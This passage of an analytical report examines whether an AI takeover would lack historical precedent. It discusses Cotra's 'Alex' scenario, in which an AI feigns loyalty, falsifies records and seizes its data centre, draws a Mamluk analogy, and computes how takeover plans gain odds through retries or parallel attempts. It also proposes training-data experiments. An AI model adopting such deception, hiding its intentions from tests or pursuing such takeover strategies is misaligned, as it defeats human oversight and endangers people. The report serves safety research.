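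4. The copies improve technology, including the chips and software they run on, until people can no longer follow what they are doing.
5. When the copies expect to succeed, they seize control of whatever determines their rewards. They might occupy the data centre, for example, or take hostage the people who enter the scores.

Cotra assumes that Magma takes only basic precautions against a takeover. She says the story is very unlikely to happen in exactly this form, but she intends its main conclusions to apply to more realistic versions too.

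| Level | Alex's takeover | Nearest precedent | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | escape the control of those who reward and punish it | servants and soldiers who overthrew their masters | no |
| Strategy | seem loyal, become indispensable, strike when likely to win | the Mamluks in Egypt, 1250 | no |
| Steps | pass tests, do research, falsify records, seize a building, multiply | spying, fraud and coups, except for multiplying | partly |
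| Details | change particular numbers in Magma's computers | none | yes |

The Mamluks were soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt bought as slaves, usually in boyhood, and trained to serve them. The sultans relied on these soldiers because they had no other loyalties in the country. In 1250 a group of them killed the sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. This closely matches Alex's strategy, and Alex is also trained for years by the people it later overthrows.

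A precedent helps only if the description it shares with the new case is action-sufficient. "Strike when likely to win" is not action-sufficient, because two plotters can both fit that description although one should strike today and the other should wait a year. About half of the more than 450 coup attempts since 1950 have failed, and most of those plotters presumably thought they would win. To choose the moment, a plotter has to know who will obey whom. The Mamluks had lived among the people they needed to judge. Alex would need the same kind of knowledge about a society that its own copies were rapidly changing, and it would have far fewer precedents at that level of detail.

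So the strategy is old, but the old cases leave the most important decision open.

### Where human precedents run out

Some features of an AI takeover may have no counterpart in history at any level detailed enough to guide action. The clearest example is an AI's ability to copy itself. Human plotters have to recruit others, who may refuse or betray them. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and probably similar aims, so most historical lessons about recruiting do not apply.

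Copies also share their mistakes. Investigators who obtain one copy can test it thousands of times and learn how the others are likely to behave, which nobody can do with a captured spy. A model that imitated human plotters would put too much effort into securing loyalty and too little into being unpredictable. Developers now run models in teams, which gives the models practice in dividing up work, but not in hiding it from people who can read their messages.

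The scale would be new as well. Conquerors have usually left some powers beyond their reach, but a lasting AI takeover would have to stop every surviving government from reversing it. Past coups are also a poor guide to how people would respond if they discovered that AI systems were seeking power.

But the AI might not have to build its worldwide reach in secret. The East India Company came to India to trade, gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, and later governed much of the subcontinent. AI systems could similarly spread through companies and governments because they are useful, and only the final seizure of control would need secret coordination.

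Having only one attempt at a takeover would not be entirely new, since coup plotters usually get only one too. But they can study other people's coups, while the first AI to try would have no earlier AI takeovers to study. The AI would still get feedback on most of its plan, because it can tell whether it is gaining money and trust, but it could not rehearse the last move.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that such an AI could manage with few rehearsals. MIRI compares it with the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. At a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, which would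 give them almost 200 years of thought every week.

The comparison is weaker for plans that involve people. Engineers can calculate a probe's path very precisely from known physical laws, but extra thinking time helps less when the missing information is about someone's intentions.

### The arithmetic of long plans

A few unfamiliar steps can ruin a long plan even if the planner is good at all the others. Suppose a takeover has 20 steps, all of which must succeed.

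| Plan | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 steps succeed 95% of the time | 0.95²⁰ | 36% |
| Three of the steps succeed only 50% of the time | 0.95¹⁷ × 0.5³ | 5% |
| The AI can retry each of those three once | 0.95¹⁷ × 0.75³ | 18% |
| The AI replaces each of those three with two familiar steps | 0.95²³ | 31% |

In the third row, a step fails only if both tries fail, which happens a quarter of the time, so it succeeds 75% of the time. Three unfamiliar steps reduce the chance of success to about a seventh of what it was, which supports titotal's view. The last row supports titotal's critics, because it shows that if the AI can find a longer route made of familiar steps, it regains most of the lost chance of success.

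These figures hold only if each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, but a failure can warn people. If half of all failed first tries exposed the plan and ended it, each of the three steps would succeed 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 62.5% of the time, and the whole plan would succeed 10% of the time instead of 18%.

A shared cause can raise the plan's odds. Suppose the three uncertain steps all depend on whether certain officials trust the AI. They then succeed or fail together, so the plan has a 0.95¹⁷ × 0.5 = 21% chance of success. Retrying would not raise that chance, because the officials' opinion would be the same.

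MIRI points out that a superintelligent AI could attempt many takeover plans at once and would need only one to work. If ten plans each had a 5% chance and were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one succeeded. Plans by the same AI would not be independent, because people who discovered one would look for others, and a single wrong belief about how people react could make them all fail.

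The number of steps also depends on how finely we divide the plan. If we split each of the 20 steps in two and keep the 95% success rate, the plan's chance of success falls from 36% to 13%, although the plan itself hasn't changed. Each smaller step would need a success rate of about 97.5% to give the original result. The arithmetic is therefore useful for comparing plans, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a takeover is unless somebody has measured the success rates of the particular steps.

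### Training drills and match day

Safe behaviour also has to carry over from familiar situations to a new one. MIRI argues that you learn nothing about whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. It argues that situations in which an AI has no real option to take over are likewise "fundamentally different" from those in which it does, so good behaviour in tests would not show that the AI is safe.

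People argued about this question at length below *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak about a book by MIRI's leaders. One commenter quoted a thought experiment from the book's online supplement, in which you want to make your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You first try him out as mock dictator of your town, but this is a poor test because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out.

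Barak replied that nobody would go straight from the town to the country. Early models do an intern's work, later ones will manage teams, and one might eventually run a real town and then a province. Barak thought it unlikely that all these Bobs would hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. When another participant compared the problem to a football team that has only trained and now faces a real match, Barak answered that there is no single match day, because models are already in use and each new one takes on a little more.

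MIRI's defenders answered that even if progress comes in small steps, at some point an AI goes from being unable to take over to being able to, and nobody can test beforehand how it will behave after that.

Another objection was that two situations can differ only in ways that don't matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. So MIRI can point out that a real chance of takeover is new, but it also has to show that this novelty would change what the AI does.

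Whether an AI takeover would be new in strategy or only in detail depends on the AI's goals. If the AI wants to help people, the fact that they have asked for help with a task may be enough to determine what it does, whether or not they could stop it from doing something else. If it behaves well only because people would otherwise correct it, what matters most is whether they can. We therefore can't tell whether the tests resemble the real situation in the relevant way until we know the AI's goals, which the tests were supposed to reveal.

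Barak's gradual path helps if some systems show bad intentions before they can take over. But suppose that systems above ability level X can reliably hide their intentions, and that a takeover becomes possible only at a higher level Y. Researchers could then catch and study deceptive systems only below X, and would have to trust that what they learned still held at Y.

Gradual progress also gives people less time to learn than it did when Barak wrote. Barak expected noticeable gaps between levels of ability partly because the length of tasks that models could complete was roughly quadrupling every year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold a year.

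### Why skills and safe behaviour might come apart

*The bullseye framework* sorts AI systems by whether they want to take over and whether they could. We can use nearly the same table to compare what happens when a real chance of takeover arises:

| | Skills carry over | Skills fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour carries over | a powerful AI that leaves people in control | a flawed tool |
| Safe behaviour fails | a takeover | a failed attempt that warns people |

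Novelty alone can't explain a successful takeover. If it damaged neither skills nor safe behaviour, the AI would be powerful and safe, and if it ruined both, the AI would try to take over and fail. titotal treats novelty as affecting skills and safe behaviour alike, and expects early AGI to produce failed takeover attempts.

People who fear that an AI's safe behaviour might not hold in a takeover emphasise that nobody could stop it any longer, which changes what it could gain by disobeying but makes none of its tasks harder. People who doubt the AI's skills emphasise that millions of alarmed people would be reacting to it, which makes its tasks harder but gives it no new goals. Since one level of description won't suit both claims equally well, it is reasonable for the two groups to use different ones. But each group has to show that the feature it emphasises matters to its claim, and can't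 rely on a general impression that a takeover would be unprecedented.

Cotra gives the clearest reason to expect an asymmetry. Alex has learned to earn reward in many different circumstances. Once it can control its rewards permanently, a takeover is the best way to keep doing what it was trained to do. Cotra stresses that Alex would be generalizing well. Its goal carries over along with its skills, and what looked like safe behaviour was only the best way to pursue that goal while people were in charge.

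Alex might also have some other goal. Cotra argues that a wish to help people is just one of many goals that would have led to the same behaviour in the laboratory. The training data fit all these goals equally well, as in the problem of green and grue. Alex's skills are less uncertain. Whichever goal Alex has, it needs an accurate picture of the world to pursue it, and training on many kinds of task rewards general knowledge of causes and of people, because memorised responses would not be enough.

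MIRI's example is the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which evolved because it led people to a good diet. It stopped doing so when people learned to make junk food, although their ingenuity still worked in the new environment. In the cyber incidents of 2026, models' skills likewise carried over to real systems better than their judgement did, but those incidents were much closer to the models' training than a takeover would be.

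Experience also corrects an AI's false beliefs more readily than its bad goals. If an AI is mistaken about how banks work, a plan based on that mistake will probably fail and the AI can learn from the failure, whereas an AI with a harmful goal may succeed repeatedly. This is a good reason to expect an AI's skills to keep up through most of a takeover, but a weaker one for the final move, where the AI would learn of its mistake too late.

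titotal thinks safe behaviour is an easier target than MIRI suggests. An AI does not have to share all human values, only enough of them not to want to kill or enslave everyone. Billions of people meet that standard, and no safety researcher designed them. Cotra doubts that people are a good comparison, because the copies of Alex would be under the almost complete control of a group that does not share their interests. People in that position might rebel without being psychopaths. titotal also concedes that skills and values are not exactly equivalent, since an AI could improve its own intelligence in a rapid, self-reinforcing way, and it is harder to imagine its values improving like that.

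On Barak's gradual path, a model that had run a town and then a province would have given people years of evidence about its behaviour, but it would also have gained much of the practice that titotal expects an AI to lack. If MIRI is right that the final step is unlike everything before it, neither the evidence nor the practice would cover that step.

MIRI uses space probes in *The Problem* to illustrate how an AI could succeed with few tests, and in the supplement to the book to illustrate how hard it is for people to make an AI safe on the first try. The two uses are compatible, because engineers who succeed on the first try rely on a good theory, and MIRI believes that people have no such theory of AI minds. By the same standard, an AI would need a good theory of how people and institutions behave when someone tries to take power from them. MIRI expects a superintelligent AI to have one,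 while titotal's doubts are mainly about the much weaker systems that would come first.

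## How could the question be decided by experiment?

Researchers can test where learned habits fail, and whether a plan has precedents, without attempting an attack or a takeover. They would agree on the levels of description, search the training data for precedents, retrain a model without some of them, and measure how its success changes with distance from the precedents that remain. All these methods exist, but researchers have mostly used them on grammar, facts, exam problems and chess positions, and applying them to strategies is still largely a proposal.

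### Fixing the levels first

If a model fails at a plan, a sceptic can describe the plan in enough detail to make it new, and if the model succeeds, the sceptic can describe it loosely enough to find a precedent. Neither result then tests the sceptic's theory. To prevent this, researchers should write down the levels, with examples of each, and what they expect at each level before they run the model.

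Two recent studies of games did part of this. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), the person who wrote the games sorted 20 families of them into four grades of difficulty before seeing any results. *GENSTRAT* (2026) used language models' results on 50 betting games to predict how strong each model would be at ten new ones, and fixed the predictions before the first match.

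People who have not seen the results should then classify the plans at each level. They should not know whether a plan worked, or whether a person or a model wrote it. They should also report how often they agree, corrected for chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 plans familiar and 10 new, and agree on 88 of them. Random labelling in the same proportions would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of plans, so κ is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 16 plans that at least one rater called new, they agreed on four. If raters agreed this poorly on what counts as a "new strategy", they would not share a clear idea of what the phrase means, and an experiment at the level of strategies could not settle much.

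Researchers have to examine the model's training data to find out whether the raters chose a level that is relevant to the model, because good agreement among the raters would not show this.

### Searching the training data

The simplest search looks for a model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds long stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. The system covers all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2-32B, an open model, and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. In one solution to a competition problem, the line that calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 also appears in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the matching document caused the answer.

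Exact matching finds precedents only at the most detailed level, that of the literal text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, did badly on code passages longer than about 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace would also miss the story of a coup retold with different names and a different country.

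Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) used a semantic search to look for training texts that match test problems in content but not in wording. They converted each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, took the closest matches to each problem, and had a language model judge them. A match counted if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem, which is close to what this report calls a precedent with an action-sufficient description.

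The training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the same series, contained such a match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the competition site CodeForces. None of the standard filters for keeping test problems out of training data would have removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the unrelated pairs. Precedents for an unusual plan may be so rare that false matches would still outnumber them. For example, if a search returned 10,000 texts and ten were real precedents, a 5% error rate would add about 500 false ones, and people would have to read them all.

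Failing to find a precedent is weaker evidence than finding one. Spiesberger and colleagues could search only 1% of the text from Olmo 3's main training stage. If the full text contained ten precedents for a plan, a random 1% sample would miss all of them about 90% of the time. The chance of missing them all would fall to 5% only if there were about 300.

Neither kind of search shows which documents affected the model. Influence functions try to estimate this without retraining the model once for every document. The influence of a training document z on an answer q is roughly

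∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L is the direction of change in the model's weights that would increase the loss fastest. H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. A document gets a high score if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

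In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked five million documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to the maths problems almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. Instead, the influential documents often showed a method, such as a formula or a piece of code for finding the slope of a line. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem also tended to influence the answers to the others.

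The precedents for these answers were therefore examples of the same method. If the same is true of plans, a model could draw on accounts of how people gained power in companies or clubs, and a search for past AI takeovers would miss those accounts. But these were school problems, and the sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the training text that a model's answer depends on. They trained small models with and without the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern or linked the two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For cases that only the full model got right, they checked whether the sentences withheld from the other model ranked among the ten most influential. The best method's success rate ranged from 30% to 86% for the four grammatical patterns and was at most 35%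 for facts. In one model, most of the top-ranked sentences for facts mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. A search for the sources of a plan might likewise return many documents about the plan's country but few about its strategy.

Outsiders can't run these searches for most commercial models because the companies keep their training data private. The developers could run them and publish the results.

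### Removing a subject or a strategy

Researchers can test whether a model needs its precedents by training it without them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with a whole subject, biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, more than 8% of the total. The filtered models had the same design as the unfiltered one and trained on the same number of tokens, so the missing text was the main difference.

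The filtered models did no better than guessing on the subject when they had to judge possible answers one at a time. Their general abilities did not suffer, and they resisted relearning the subject during further training on 300 million tokens about it. But when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well, so filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to apply it.

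Strategies would be harder to filter out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering has worked much less well against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, and suspect that it suits precise facts found in a small share of documents. Pretending to be loyal until the right moment is a general strategy that appears in history books, novels and office gossip, often without any word that a filter could look for.

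Filtered data can also contain indirect evidence of what was removed. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that models still learned many grammatical patterns after researchers had removed the sentences that showed them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the source of this ability. For each of 15 patterns, they set aside the sentences matched by a filter for direct examples and found the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Retraining without those 60,000 lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 points more than retraining without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

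A model can even infer a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a language model trained on documents that gave only an unnamed city's distances from other cities inferred that the city was Paris, although such inferences were often unreliable.

One precaution is to remove more than necessary and then check the rest by hand, as *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) did with grammar. Even if reviewers read 1,000 random documents and find no trace of the removed material, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 documents in a collection of 100 million.

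The comparison model must also match the filtered one in everything except what the researchers removed. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained one small chess model on puzzles and another on positions from computer games. The puzzle model found the right move in 82% of test positions, and the game model in 2%. But the puzzle model also had about 240 times as many positions to learn from, so the gap may not be due to the kind of example, and Tang draws only a cautious conclusion.

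Practice also counts as training data. In the strategy game *TextCraft* (2026), a teacher model wrote each student model a handbook based on the student's practice games, and the advice countered whatever the practice opponent had done. Researchers who delete a strategy from the training text may reintroduce it by letting the model practise against opponents whose play makes it a good response.

### Plotting success against distance

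Removal compares two conditions, while a curve can show where performance begins to fall. The researchers would measure how far each test case is from its nearest precedent at every level, for instance by counting the details one would have to change to make them match. They could then fit

log-odds of success = a − b₁d₁ − b₂d₂ − … − c × difficulty,

where d₁ is the distance at the most detailed level, d₂ the distance at the next, and so on. A large b₁ would mean that new wording is enough to cause failure. If only the b for strategy is large, the model copes with new details but not with new strategies.

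These distances usually grow together, so the test needs cases that separate them, such as a familiar strategy in an unfamiliar setting and the reverse. It also needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model, because unfamiliar problems are often harder for everyone.

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) drew a simple version of such a curve with three bands of 500 chess positions each. They set the language models to use as little reasoning as possible.

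| Chess positions | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Reached by 20 random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The quality of the legal moves also fell, but a random position may be harder to play. Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on the illegal moves, since the rules are the same in every position. However, about 14% of Claude's answers, nearly half of those counted as illegal, were not properly written moves. The overall pattern was the same when Pleiss and colleagues read the moves in a second notation.

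More reasoning helped GPT-5 in all three bands of positions. Its average loss per move, in hundredths of a pawn, fell from about 51 to 12 in common positions and from about 846 to 299 in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memory, because the percentage improvement was smaller in random positions. That doesn't necessarily follow, since the absolute improvement was by far the largest in random positions, where memory could help least.

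### Tests that are less new than they look

A problem written after a model's training cutoff can't be in its training data, but it may have the same structure as many problems that are. The ten new games in *GENSTRAT* did not exist when the models were trained, but they came from the same generator as the first 50, and the models' rankings on the two sets were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.96. The later browser flaws on which OpenAI retested Astra may likewise resemble flaws in its training data. A cutoff is more informative when it removes a whole body of ideas, as with talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931.

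Leaving a category out of training does not guarantee that it will be novel to the model. *LeAct* (2026) trained a model on a small poker game with the card ranks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, then tested it on 3, 5, 7, 9 and jack. None of the test ranks appeared in training, but four of the five lie between two ranks that did.

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) found this problem on a large scale. They ran more than 700 tests on three databases of materials. In each test, they trained a model without one class of materials, such as everything containing magnesium, and had it predict a property of the materials in that class, usually the energy involved in forming them from their elements. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

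Most of the tests were easy. On one database, a neural network scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out a single element, and a much simpler model did so in 68%. Both models describe an element by properties such as its place in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data can still lie among elements that were included.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the test materials fell in regions that the training data covered in the model's own representation:

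| Left out of training | Share of test materials in covered regions |
|---|---|
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Materials containing magnesium | 76% |
| Materials containing oxygen | 13% |

R² was close to 0 for the oxygen materials outside the covered regions and above 0.9 for the few inside them. More data did not always help in such cases. When Li and colleagues left out hydrogen materials and trained a model on 100 times as many other materials, its average error on hydrogen materials became five times as large.

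They measured coverage on a two-dimensional map, which is a weakness because Balestriero and colleagues showed that such maps can make extrapolation look like interpolation. But the map did separate good predictions from bad ones, so it probably captured something real.

A test of strategy needs the same check. Suppose researchers remove every example of a false retreat from the training data, but the model represents it as another kind of bluff and has seen thousands of bluffs. Success would then show that "false retreat" was too fine a category to be new for this model. Conversely, in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), the internal activity of models trained on a board game clearly distinguished impossible boards from legal ones, yet the models kept making ordinary moves. Researchers should therefore measure both the representation and the behaviour.

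### A hypothetical experiment

The following experiment is hypothetical. In a game about trade between islands, players can use several kinds of strategy, including decoys, where a player sends ships towards one island to draw rivals away from another. Researchers train one model on records of games that include every kind of strategy, and a second on the same amount of data with no decoys. They also keep decoys out of the second model's practice games. Both models are trained from scratch because ordinary text describes many decoys, such as the Trojan horse, and pretraining on it would expose the models to them.

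They test both models in positions where a decoy is by far the best plan. A player who knows every other strategy wins 10% of these games, and the model with full data wins 60%.

If the second model wins 55%, it hardly needed the examples. With 400 games per model, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so the 5-point drop could be due to chance. The researchers should repeat the training several times, look for leftover traces of the examples, and watch the games to confirm that the model uses decoys. If it does, the model could use this family of strategies without a precedent.

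If the model wins 10%, it does no better than a player who has never thought of a decoy. The researchers should check that it still plays well in other positions, since the filter may have removed something more general. They could also add one sentence to the prompt explaining what a decoy is. If the model then wins 50%, it already had the skills and lacked only the idea.

A third arm repeats the test without written reasoning, so each model has to move immediately. Suppose the model with full data still wins 50% of the time.

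| Model trained without decoys | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 55% | 47% | its learned habits already extend to decoys |
| Outcome B | 55% | 12% | it works out the decoy during the game |
| Outcome C | 10% | 10% | it can do neither |

The full-data model is a necessary baseline because reasoning may help with familiar strategies too. In outcome B, reasoning adds 43 points for the model without decoys and 10 for the model with them. The 33-point difference is the extra help reasoning gives when the precedent is missing.

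If precedent is judged at the level of the family of strategies, outcome A counts against the first premise of the argument from lack of precedent, that habits work only near precedent. Outcome B supports that premise but counts against the fourth, that language models are too poor at counterfactual simulation. The argument predicts outcome C.

Switching off written reasoning separates habit from simulation only imperfectly, because a network may simulate a few moves ahead within its layers before it writes anything, and a long written plan may follow a memorised method. Experimenters could also change one rule so that decoys no longer work. A model that works out consequences should then stop using decoys, while one that relies on habit would probably keep using them.

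### What no safe experiment can reproduce

No safe test can give an AI a real chance to take over, which MIRI considers the crucial difference between a test and the real situation. A game cannot reproduce how governments, armies and millions of frightened people would react. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Failing a test would not prove that a model is incapable. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about attempts to extract dangerous knowledge from a model. Such attempts establish only a lower bound on what can be extracted, because someone else with better prompts or tools might get more.

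Several tests could still partly answer the question. Blind raters could classify each step of published takeover scenarios, and developers could search their training data for precedents for each step. Neither would require a model to act on a plan. Volunteers could also play long games of negotiation and alliance against models trained without examples of some family of strategies. Unlike fixed computer opponents, human players would notice and adapt.

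Researchers could repeat these games with each new generation of models. If each generation recovered more of the missing strategies, lack of precedent would become a less reliable protection. If newer models kept improving at familiar strategies but stayed near 10% on the missing ones, the argument that lack of precedent offers protection would gain support, at least for models trained in a similar way.
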